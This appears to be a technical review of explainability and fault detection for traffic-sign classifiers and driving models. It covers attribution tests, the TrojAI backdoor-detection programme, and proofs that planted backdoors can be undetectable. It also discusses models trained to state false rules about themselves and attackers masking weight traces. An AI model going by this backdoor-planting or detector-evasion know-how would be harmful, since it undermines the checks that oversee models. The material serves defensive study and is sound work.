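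AlRegib and Prabhushankar criticise these tests for a different reason. They compared two maps for a chest scan of a COVID patient, and neither highlighted the diseased area. The network classified the scan correctly when it was masked using either map, but with more confidence for one of them, so deletion and insertion tests would score that map higher. They regard this as a failure of the tests. But if the network recognises COVID by the wrong features, a faithful map should show those features, and a map that highlighted the disease would conceal the network's fault.

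#### Removing parts of a sign classifier

PRYSTINE, a European research project on sensors for automated driving, produced a small classifier for traffic signs and lights with a precision of 94.73% on GTSRB. Engineers tested which parts of the network it needed by removing kernels from its fourth layer, which has 256 kernels, each with a 5 by 5 activation map. They set a 3 by 3 region of these maps to zero, measured how much each kernel contributed to the decisions, and permanently removed the kernels that seemed to contribute least. They used 500 images to choose the kernels and another 500 to measure the result.

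| Kernels removed | Share of the layer | Loss of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 14 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| 45 | 17.6% | 6% |

If the measurements had identified kernels that the network didn't use, removing them should have had almost no effect on precision. Removing the eight least important of 256 kernels lost 1.4% of the precision, which suggests that they did matter. The engineers report no comparison with removing eight kernels chosen at random, so the table can't show whether the measurements were better than guessing.

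The position of the mask may be part of the problem. In the engineers' example, the mask covers the centre of the map, and the next step keeps only the largest of the 25 values. If a kernel responds most strongly to the rim of the sign, masking the centre would leave its largest value unchanged. The kernel could then appear unused even if the network relied on it to recognise the outline.

### The reference image matters more than the path

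The problem of choosing what replaces removed pixels also affects the maps themselves. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the reference, so a black pixel gets zero credit if the reference is black. The digits on a speed-limit sign are black, so with a black reference, a map for a 30 sign could give them no credit, even if the network recognized them perfectly, and assign all the credit to the white around them.

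Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 attribution methods using nine measures, three sets of images and two networks. Several recent methods replace the straight line from the black image with a curved path produced by an image-generating model. The curved paths were meant to avoid unnatural images along the way, but they brought no consistent benefit. Averaging over several random-noise reference images, with straight lines and no image generator, ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

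This is useful to an engineer choosing a method, since the winner is simple and needs no additional model. The comparison doesn't establish that the winning maps are faithful, because the nine measures include deletion and insertion, which have the weaknesses that Picard and colleagues describe, and because the highest-ranked method may still not be good enough.

### Testing explanations on known rules

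Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using a network whose rule they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each has one simple behaviour, such as one input cancelling another or the output depending on either of two inputs. They do this because a network trained on data that follow a rule may learn a different one. Like unit tests in software, these cases can also expose programming mistakes, and they revealed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

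Rules with "or" are especially relevant to stop signs, which people designed to be recognisable in more than one way. Suppose a network outputs "stop" if it detects either the octagon or the lettering. When both are visible, hiding only one doesn't change the output. A method that removes one part at a time would therefore assign no importance to either, while SHAP would divide the credit equally between them.

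*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests this on models that make decisions about text, after planting rules in them that depend on certain words. When a rule had several alternative trigger words, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, found the triggers with a precision of only 0.494. Removing one word at a time scored between 0.640 and 0.663 on rules with alternatives, while a standard version of SHAP and a variant developed for these models scored between 0.968 and 0.988.

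#### Predicting what a model will do next

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding task. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, such as "yes if logging is off and the risk is above 70". Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. Another language model, the auditor, received ten examples of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one explanation method, and had to predict that model's answers to new inputs.

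A third of the models had learned to state their real rule, a third had learned to state a false rule that used different fields, and a third had not been trained to explain themselves. When the stated rules were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any method for looking inside it. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attribution improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to follow a decision through the network step by step, did not reliably help.

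Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason: gradients tracked which fields affected the answer, while the other methods mostly picked up which fields and values were present. Linear probes can also pick up information that is present but doesn't affect the answer.

A gain of 3 to 5 points is real but small, especially since the rules were simple and the auditor knew what kind of input to expect. The models worked with text, so the result may not carry over to images. But the test is a better measure of whether an explanation is useful than most, because the auditor had to make predictions that could be wrong.

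### Whether people notice a wrong explanation

A faithful explanation can still fail if the reader misses the important part. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to judge a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. For each of 60 scenes, the AI gave its classification and showed five snippets from other pictures to represent what it had detected. Müller had chosen the snippets by hand to match the scene in some respects and not in others. The participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

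| What the snippets showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Right action, right position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Various actions, right position | 54.8 |
| The same wrong action every time, right position | 56.6 |
| Right action, various positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface detail in common, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

People noticed when the snippets misrepresented where somebody was relative to the tracks, which is what makes a scene dangerous. But they didn't distinguish an AI that seemed to generalise over actions from one that consistently mistook walking for standing. Only 35% of their descriptions of the wrong-action snippets mentioned an action.

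Whether participants agreed with the verdict also had a large effect on their ratings. They gave irrelevant explanations average ratings of 44 to 51 when they agreed, but gave even precise explanations only 33 to 41 when they disagreed. A correct answer can therefore make up for a poor explanation, which isn't unreasonable given that the question was about the AI's whole performance. A reviewer of a sign classifier that is right 99% of the time would nearly always agree with its verdicts.

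The participants were novices, and Müller notes that train drivers pay more attention to people's actions. The study used no real AI, so it measures how people react to mismatches rather than how often explanation methods produce them.

### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some end-to-end driving models produce a written reason along with their planned path. For example, a model might plan to slow down and write that the car ahead is braking. These reasons are easier to read than a coloured map, but the model learned to produce them, so they may have little to do with how it chose the path.

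Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested whether the reasons a driving model gives and the paths it plans change together. They ran Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model that plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They then reran every scene under each of eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. This gave 15,968 comparisons with the undisturbed scenes.

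| Written reason after the disturbance | Comparisons | Mean change in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | 10,525 | 4.1 m |
| Different | 5,443 | 21.8 m |

Each distance combines the differences at all 64 points, so dividing it by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical difference per point. This is about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't, a ratio of more than five.

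A change in wording could therefore serve as an alarm. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a change in the path of more than 5 metres, or about 0.6 metres per point, as unsafe. When the wording changed, the path change was unsafe in 83% of cases. But the wording changed in only 65% of the unsafe cases. In the rest, about 2,500 of 7,000, the model gave exactly the same reason as before.

The link was weakest under the heaviest noise, when it would have been most useful. The alarm then went off in 27% of the cases where the path had hardly changed, compared with 4% under the lightest noise. The model wrote with equal confidence that the lane ahead was clear whether the picture was good or badly damaged. In the dark pictures, 39% of the reasons changed, although the path's average error grew by only 5 centimetres.

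Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the relationship is a correlation. The same misreading of the picture could change both the words and the path without either affecting the other. They also found that the paths were 11.8% more accurate on average when the model wrote out its reasons. However, the comparison limited the model to a single token of text, so the benefit might come from the extra computation and not from what the reasons said.

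A more direct test would change the written reason but not the picture. A tester could replace "the car ahead is braking" with "the road is clear" before the model plans its path. If the path stayed the same, the written reason wouldn't be what made the car slow down. The alarm isn't ready for use in a car either, because it needs an undisturbed version of the same scene for comparison.

### Imperfect explanations can still be useful

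Defenders of these methods can reply that an engineer can find a fault without a perfect explanation. The map of the missing stop sign suggested a specific weakness that an engineer could confirm or rule out with a few edited pictures. If the suggestion is wrong, the engineer has lost only a few hours. A driving model's written reasons could also provide a warning, even if they don't influence the steering.

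*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) uses explanations to guide changes to computer-generated training images of vehicles. SHAP maps for 100 test images showed a larger share of positive credit inside the box around the vehicle when the detector was trained on both real and synthetic images than when it was trained on real images alone. Engineers can then test the retrained detector on new images, and the result doesn't depend on whether the maps were faithful.

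This is a good argument for using explanations to look for problems, but a much weaker one for using them as reassurance. If a map points to a fault, an engineer can check it. A map that shows no fault is useful only if the method would have shown one had it existed, and establishing that requires evidence about how often the method misses faults.

### An experiment that would settle more of the dispute

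The most informative experiment would combine the known rules of XAI-Units and Pando with realistic pictures of signs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) already uses image classifiers with planted triggers, so researchers know which pixels set off the wrong class. But a trigger is an exception added to a network whose ordinary rules remain unknown, and for a sign classifier, researchers would want to know the rule for the sign itself.

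The pictures wouldn't be hard to produce. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, generated 105,500 images of 211 German sign classes with software that lets them control the lighting and other conditions, partly in order to test explanations. Researchers could use similar software to separate the outline from the lettering, as Dankworth and colleagues did with their invented signs, and train networks on four different definitions of a stop sign. Before explaining anything, they would check on new images that each network followed its definition. The last column gives the credit that an exact SHAP calculation should assign, if the output is 1 for "stop" and 0 for anything else:

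| Planted rule | Blank octagon | Round sign with STOP | Credit for outline and lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | stop | other | 1 and 0 |
| Lettering only | other | stop | 0 and 1 |
| Either is enough | stop | stop | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | other | other | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The researchers would train several networks for each rule, since retraining alone changes a network, and add an edge detector and a map of random credit as controls. They could then score every method against the last column. They could also use the task from Pando and ask engineers to predict how a network would classify signs with faded letters or hidden corners. An explanation method would have to make those predictions more accurate than predictions by engineers who saw the same number of the network's classifications but no maps.

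The last two rows show why the prediction task is necessary. SHAP correctly assigns the same credit under both rules. But if snow covers the letters, a network that needs only one of the two features still outputs "stop", while a network that needs both misses the sign. An engineer has to cover the letters and run the classifier again to tell the two networks apart.

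## Whether looking inside finds planted and accidental faults

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the letters on a stop sign can test this by covering them. But nobody would think to try the particular yellow sticker that makes a poisoned model read stop signs as speed limits. Inspecting the network would add something that ordinary testing can't if it let engineers find such a fault without having the sticker.

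### The TrojAI competition

Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced in 2019 and concluded with a final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues write there that NIST trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them poisoned. In each round, NIST released one set of models, labelled to show which were poisoned, and research teams used them to build detectors. It kept a second set on its own servers, where it ran the teams' detectors without an internet connection and returned the scores. This prevented the teams from identifying poisoned models by examining them by hand. NIST used a third set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second through repeated submissions.

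The early rounds used sign classifiers like those in the NIST measurements. For round 4, the Department of Commerce's *image-classification-feb2021-train* lists 1,008 models for developing detectors, and NIST withheld two more sets of 288 models each.

The models' high accuracy made the task fairer, because a detector can mistake a badly trained network that keeps misreading one sign for a poisoned one. False alarms of this kind remained a major problem throughout the programme. Some models were also mislabelled. According to NIST's *image classification jun2020*, the page for round 1, a software bug left two of the "poisoned" models without any trigger.

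TrojAI eventually scored detectors mainly by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

### Detectors that read the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of poisoning in the network's weights without running the network on any images. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) uses only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. During training, each image pushes the row of its labelled class towards the image's features and the other rows away from them. Suppose an attacker has labelled stickered signs from all 43 classes as "speed limit 80". Training then pushes the "80" row towards the features of every class, and each other row towards the features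 of only its own class. In most networks these features can't be negative, so the average weight in the "80" row should be unusually high.

Fields and colleagues measure this with a standard test for a single outlier. If $w_1$ is the highest row average, $w_2$ the second highest and $w_{\min}$ the lowest, then

$$Q = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{w_1 - w_{\min}}$$

For example, if the highest average is 0.012, the next is −0.003 and the lowest is −0.010, then $Q$ is 0.015/0.022, or 0.68. For a network with eight classes, a $Q$ above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence.

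This test completely separated 20 clean classifiers from 40 poisoned ones, all trained on GTSRB. On TrojAI models whose triggers were stickers, it missed 2% of the poisoned models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For triggers that recolour the whole image, the paper's text reports a 2% miss rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, but its table gives a 16.3% miss rate at the same false-alarm rate.

The argument applies only to triggers that work on every class. A sticker that affects only stop signs pushes the "80" row towards the features of one additional class, so it should leave a much weaker trace. An attacker who knows about the test can also mask the trace. When Fields and colleagues tried this on GTSRB, accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, which might make a customer suspicious.

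#### What a flag is worth

Half of the models in TrojAI are poisoned, but a car maker would expect far fewer. Suppose one in 1,000 supplied classifiers is poisoned, and a detector misses 2% of those and flags 3.8% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 classifiers, it would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag about 3,800. Only about one flagged classifier in 40 would be poisoned, so the car maker would need a way to check each flagged classifier.

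#### A detector without a theory

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat each weight as a separate measurement. They select the 1,000 weights that best distinguish clean from poisoned models in a set of labelled examples, then fit a linear classifier to those weights.

Huster and colleagues also tested whether poisoned networks have larger weights overall, because a poisoned network has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weights predicted poisoning no better than chance. But a program given the size of each layer's weights separately classified 64% of new models correctly. They acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why these numbers should work.

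The linear detector generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same architecture. The order of a network's units also matters, because two networks can do the same calculation with their units arranged differently. Sorting the weights in each layer by size makes the original order irrelevant. This raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on GTSRB classifiers trained from random starting weights, but it mostly made detection worse for networks that shared a pretrained starting point.

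### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes the network assign all clean images of one class, such as stop signs, to another class. It repeats the search for other pairs of classes and compares the sizes of the changes. A planted trigger often stands out because a much smaller change is enough.

The search is slow because 43 classes form 1,806 such pairs. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a method that concentrates on the classes where the search is progressing fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

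Clean networks complicate the search because some pairs of signs differ very little. A small patch over the first digit can turn a 30 sign into an 80 sign, and the network should classify it as 80. Ex-Ray, a method by the same team, is designed to recognise such cases by exchanging activations between images of two classes. If giving a 30 sign the activations of some units from an 80 sign makes the network classify it as 80, and the reverse exchange makes the network classify the 80 sign as 30, those units carry the normal difference between the classes. If a suspicious patch mainly changes the same units, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. This improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%, which is good evidence that knowing what some units do can help with detection.

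The table compares the best AUC from trigger inversion with that of Huster and colleagues' standard linear detector:

| TrojAI round | Task | Trigger inversion | Linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | sign classification | 0.91 | not reported |
| 2 (August 2020) | sign classification | 0.91 | not reported |
| 3 (December 2020) | sign classification | 0.92 | not reported |
| 4 (February 2021) | sign classification | 0.93 | not reported |
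| 10 (August 2022) | object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 (September 2022) | sign classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 13 (February 2023) | object detection | 0.93 | 0.52 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.93 still ranks about one in 14 pairs of clean and poisoned models in the wrong order. These are also the best scores, and another team's trigger inversion reached only 0.61 in round 4. The linear detector did extremely well in round 11 but no better than guessing in round 13, where the test models differed from the training models in both their data and their triggers.

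### Detectors on unfamiliar models

A manufacturer would have to use a detector on models that the detector's developers had never seen. NIST tested this by running detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used synthetic traffic signs, but many detectors did much worse outside their own round. One team's round 4 detectors did well in that round and poorly in the others. Another team's did well in rounds 4 and 2, and reasonably well in round 3.

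NIST also tried to identify the kinds of model that detectors tend to misclassify. In round 4, poisoned models with lower accuracy were harder to classify, while in round 11 higher accuracy made detection harder. The round 4 analysis covered only about 300 of some 900 million possible combinations of settings. An assessor therefore can't yet tell from a classifier's properties whether a particular detector will be reliable on it.

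Moving from images to text was even harder. The general idea often carried over, but Reese and colleagues report that each new domain required significant work.

#### Larger models

Weight analysis becomes less reliable as models grow, because a planted fault can be spread over more weights. Huster and colleagues suggest giving a network no more capacity than its task needs, so that poisoning would be easier to notice. Their suggestion is consistent with NIST's idea that a hidden class should change how a network uses its capacity. It is also a reason to prefer small sign classifiers like IDSIA's to ResNet101.

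The largest TrojAI models were language models with up to nine billion parameters. Two teams achieved a perfect AUC in one language-model round, but the test set had only 12 models, and their triggers produced fixed phrases that were easy to detect. The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a particular word. This problem is more serious for driving models that contain a language model than for a sign classifier.

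### Removing a fault

When a detector flags a classifier, the manufacturer may want to repair it instead of throwing it away. TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity:

$$F = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of images with the trigger on which the fault occurs. A repair that lowers $A$ from 100% to 7% and keeps 96% of the original accuracy scores 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89.

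On sign classifiers, after a simple method removed some of the weights, the triggers still worked on 24% of images. The same method reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%, so using it after a false alarm would badly damage a good classifier. The best method, which used a second network to correct the classifier's activations, reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on ordinary images at 96% or more. In a separate test of this method, the triggers still worked on 18% of images, or 29% if the clean reference images came from a different source.

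Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. For a safety case, a repaired classifier is a new one with an unknown remaining fault. If the manufacturer has the training data, finding the altered images and retraining would probably be better.

### A proof that some faults can't be found

Better detectors won't find every planted fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer.

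Their first theorem concerns a customer who can run the classifier on any input but can't look inside it. The supplier can plant a hidden fault in any classifier so that no efficient program can find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nobody can forge without the secret key. Finding an input that triggers the fault without the supplier's key would be just as hard, so no practical amount of testing would reveal it. A customer who could open the model might still notice the added machinery.

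The second theorem assumes the customer has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain training methods. In the main one, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training changes only the last layer. The supplier follows the method exactly but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. To detect this, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. A similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

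If their assumptions hold, these theorems together rule out a general method that could certify any model from any supplier. They don't show that all poisoned classifiers are undetectable. NIST planted the faults in its sign classifiers by altering training images, and good detectors found most of them. The second theorem also doesn't cover a network like ResNet101, in which every layer learns. A manufacturer can avoid a dishonest supplier by training the network itself, but it could still unknowingly collect poisoned images.

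A fault that nobody can detect may still be removable. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repair could avoid some of the difficulties of detecting faults perfectly.

### Natural trojans

Networks that nobody has tampered with can also have weaknesses that work like triggers, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". In one of their examples, a model learns to classify buildings in aerial photographs. Schools in the training images often have a football pitch, while military bases rarely do, so the model may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. This is an ordinary shortcut, but an adversary who knew about it could build a pitch to disguise a base, with much the same result as if someone had planted a trigger.

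The evaluation team measured a related weakness in the sign classifiers of round 11. For both clean and poisoned models, a program searched for patches that would make the network misread a sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, similar to the planted stickers. In some cases, the program had rediscovered a planted trigger. Excluding those, the success rates for clean and poisoned models were about the same, and no small patch on a sign worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

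The content of the patch mattered too. Small patches of random noise, or pictures of an unfamiliar sign, almost always worked on fewer than 10% of images. Plain black patches sometimes did better, but the patches found by the search did best.

The team concludes that natural weaknesses are a different class of fault and didn't distort the competition's scores. That is reasonable as a conclusion about the scores, but a safety engineer needs to know about natural weaknesses too. If a small sticker makes a clean classifier misread half of all stop signs, the classifier has a serious defect, even though nobody planted it. TrojAI would have marked a detector wrong for flagging this classifier, so some of the competition's false alarms may have been real defects.

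The report uses the same term for two different problems. The football pitch was correlated with one class in the training data, but a patch found by a search may not be, so finding such a patch doesn't show that the network learned a shortcut.

### Finding accidental faults

For shortcuts, the final report proposes a statistical test of whether the error rate for a class changes with some property of the images. Suppose a classifier misreads a fraction $p$ of $n$ stop signs at dusk and a fraction $p'$ of $n'$ stop signs in daylight. With $p^*$ as the error rate for both groups together, the score is

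$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

If the classifier misreads 24 of 300 signs at dusk and 6 of 300 in daylight, $p^*$ is 5% and $S$ is about 3.4. In a single comparison, chance would produce a score this high less than one time in a thousand.

The report suggests using the highest score over all classes and properties to measure the whole model's weakness. But 43 classes and ten properties give 430 comparisons. If these are independent, chance alone would produce at least one score of 3.4 or higher roughly 15% of the time. Repeated photographs of the same sign would make false discoveries more likely, so engineers should confirm a high score on new signs.

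This test needs only the classifier's answers and a record of the conditions in each image, so it doesn't involve looking inside the network. It can't find a problem linked to a condition that nobody recorded.

Another approach is to look for what a network's failures have in common. In 2022, Attaoui, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand introduced SAFE, which collects the images that a network gets wrong. A second network, already trained on ordinary photographs, turns each image into a list of features, and a clustering program groups images with similar features. An engineer examines each group and tries to name the cause. One group might contain signs in deep shadow, and another signs partly hidden by branches. The engineer can then collect more images like these and retrain the classifier.

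SAFE analyses the images on which a network failed, without looking inside the network. HUDD, an earlier method from the same research group, did look inside, by grouping maps of how much each of the network's units had contributed to the errors. In automotive case studies, SAFE was better at identifying the different causes and used less time and memory. For accidental faults that already show up in tests, looking at the failed images may therefore be more useful than looking at the network. SAFE can't help with a planted trigger unless some of the failed images contain it.

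### Flags and reasons

A detector can correctly flag a poisoned model without showing what is wrong with it. One TrojAI team acknowledges that weight analysis gives a probability that a fault exists but no trigger as evidence. An engineer given only this probability doesn't know which sign is affected or what to test next.

Trigger inversion can provide a reason, because it produces a patch that the engineer can try on new images. In round 11, the evaluation team examined the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images in poisoned models. Of the patches that started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong class as that trigger. Most of the patches that reproduced a trigger's effect also looked similar to it. In one exception, a patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted trigger that recoloured the image. An engineer who relied on that patch would have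 looked for stickers and missed the real trigger.

Attribution maps can also serve as input to a detector. A team at Boston University computed maps for clean and poisoned models and trained a second classifier to recognise the poisoned ones from their maps. The team's theory was that a poisoned model gives too much weight to the features in its trigger. In a TrojAI round on detecting malicious PDF files, the classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.99. It learned from labelled examples which patterns indicate poisoning, so the result shows that the maps contain useful information, but not that a person could have used them to find the fault.

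PDFs were also an easier case than photographs, because the models took only 135 numbers as input, such as the page count. The Boston team warns that its results depend heavily on the choice of reference input, and that the method may not suit object detection, where triggers usually don't stand out in the maps.

| Method | What the engineer receives | Is it a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | probability of poisoning | no |
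| Attribution-based detection | probability of poisoning | no |
| Trigger inversion | a patch and the wrong class it causes | yes, if the patch works on new images and resembles the real trigger |
| Error rates by condition | a condition with more errors | partly, since something else may vary with it |
| Failure clustering | groups of similar misread images | only after a person finds and tests a common cause |

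Most of the successes in TrojAI therefore came from statistical detectors and automated searches. Ex-Ray is the clearest case where information about a network's internal features improved the result, but a program, rather than a person, interpreted those features.

### A fairer comparison

TrojAI ranked detectors against one another. A different experiment would be needed to establish whether looking inside a sign classifier reveals more faults than a determined tester would find from outside.

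The organisers could train 200 sign classifiers, 140 of them without any deliberate fault. They could poison ten and give the other 50 a shortcut by choosing biased training images, for example by taking most of the 30 km/h signs from pictures at dusk. Two groups of engineers would get the same classifiers and the same number of hours, and would not be told which classifiers were faulty. Both groups could run the classifiers on any images, including edited ones, but only the second could inspect the networks.

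Each group would have to report a fault as a prediction, such as "this model classifies 80 signs at dusk as 30 signs". The organisers would check every prediction on new images and count confirmed faults and false reports. They should report planted faults and shortcuts separately, because inspection might help with one and not the other. If the second group found more faults without making more false reports, that would show that inspection helps. To test whether the explanations caused the improvement, the organisers could add a third group that received only the detectors' probabilities.

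NIST already has 1,835 models left over from round 4, some of which it rejected because they weren't accurate enough. The rejected models may be a good place to look for accidental faults.

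## What safety standards and regulators ask an explanation to provide

Engineers can use an image patch that makes a classifier misread stop signs, or a list of conditions in which it fails, to help repair the classifier, but it is less clear how a safety assessor can use either. Safety standards and regulations set out what a manufacturer must establish and mostly leave the method open. They call for the causes of errors, the gaps in the data and the reasons for incidents, so an explanation is useful as evidence if it helps establish one of these.

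### Clauses and annexes

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) reviews the automotive standards and AMLAS clause by clause for requirements that an explanation might meet. The central one is in ISO/PAS 8800. Clause 6.7.1 describes a chain of events that starts with a triggering condition, such as low sun. The condition exposes a weakness in the AI component, which may have been trained on too few such images. The component then makes an error, such as classifying a stop sign as a priority road sign, and the error spreads through the system until the car fails to brake. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains.

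ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, but only in an informative annex. ISO documents put their requirements in numbered clauses, and a manufacturer can ignore the guidance in informative annexes and still conform.

| Subject | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors, faults and weaknesses | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 13.3.1–13.3.3 | requirement |
| Gaps in a dataset | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | main text |
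| Conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour | ISO 21448, clause 7 | main text |
| Locating a fault after an incident | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14.8 | main text |
| Causal diagrams, counterfactual analysis | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 13.4.3 and 9.5.4 | techniques listed in the main text |
| Explainability as a property of AI systems | ISO/PAS 8800, Annex D | annex |
| More on monitoring and incidents | ISO/PAS 8800, Annexes F and G | informative annexes |

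A manufacturer that claims conformity therefore has to look for causes, but it can choose how. According to Skoglund and colleagues, engineers usually respond to a failed test by estimating the danger, tracing the error to the requirements, the dataset or the design of the model, and correcting whichever was at fault. They also list explainability techniques as one of seven kinds of test for AI systems, alongside statistical testing and robustness testing. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) includes poor explainability among the shortcomings that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. The countermeasures the paper names from the standard are redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, none of which produces an explanation.

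Engineers can also meet the requirements on data without looking inside the network. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 meant to find insufficiencies that could affect safety. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the standard recommends a safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. One suitable method applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each property of the data. For traffic signs, this might produce "no stop signs at night", "fewer signs in rain" and "wrong speed limit on the label". An engineer can check for all three using the images and their records.

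An explanation also cannot establish what error rate is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A manufacturer could therefore understand exactly why its classifier misreads one stop sign in 10,000 and still not know whether that error rate is acceptable.

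ISO 21448 comes closest to recommending the kind of explanation that researchers try to produce. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) report in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that it recommends analysing how interpretable machine-learning software is, to show that decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. A manufacturer can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion. For a sign classifier, it would mean showing that a "stop" classification depends on the sign and not on the hedge behind it. However, the analysis is only recommended, and testing the classifier on images with edited backgrounds might satisfy the recommendation as well as an attribution map would.

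Hawkins and colleagues offer AMLAS as guidance only, but they use "shall" for the elements that anyone following it has to include. One of these is to determine the concrete failure conditions through which the component's output contributes to a hazard. This means tracing how a misread sign affects the planner, the brakes and what the car does at the junction, but not which units caused the misreading. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, while interpretability appears in related work.

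Under AMLAS, an engineer still has a reason to want an explanation of the classifier's internal workings. If verification shows that the classifier misses its target in some conditions, the engineer has to revise the data, the training or even the requirement. Knowing why the classifier failed would help the engineer choose which to revise.

### European and UN rules

The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI apply to cars mostly indirectly. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* describes the Act as mandating transparency, robustness and human oversight for high-risk uses such as automated driving. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts AI in vehicles that fall under EU type approval from most of its high-risk obligations. Type approval is the procedure in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. The European Commission must take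 the Act's high-risk obligations into account when it writes type-approval rules for AI safety components.

Even where the Act's transparency article applies in full, it requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it properly. This is a much weaker requirement than explaining how a network represents a stop sign. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is similarly undemanding. Its original 2020 version requires a manufacturer to explain the software's outline architecture and identify the design methods and tools. A diagram of layers and a description of the training process could plausibly meet this requirement, although neither reveals which features of a sign the network uses.

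### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The standards' demand for causes is hard to interpret because "cause" can mean several things. Priyadershi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions into three levels.

Suppose engineers have 1,000 photographs of stop signs. Heavy cloud darkens a scene and brings rain, so most of the photographs taken in rain are dark. The classifier misreads 10% of dark photographs and 1% of bright ones, whether or not it is raining.

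| | Dark | Bright | Total misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 40 of 400 | 1 of 100 | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |
| Dry | 10 of 100 | 4 of 400 | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |

The first level is association. The classifier misreads wet signs almost three times as often as dry ones. This association would help predict errors, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that raindrops confuse the network.

An intervention means changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. If the engineer could add rain to all 1,000 scenes without darkening them, the classifier would misread 55, and if the engineer removed the rain from all of them, it would still misread 55. Pearl writes an intervention as $do(x)$. When darkness $z$ is the only thing that distorts the comparison, the engineer can calculate the result from the existing pictures:

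$$P(\text{misread} \mid do(\text{rain})) = \sum_z P(\text{misread} \mid \text{rain}, z)\,P(z) = 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5.5\%$$

The same sum for dry pictures also gives 5.5%, so rain has no effect.

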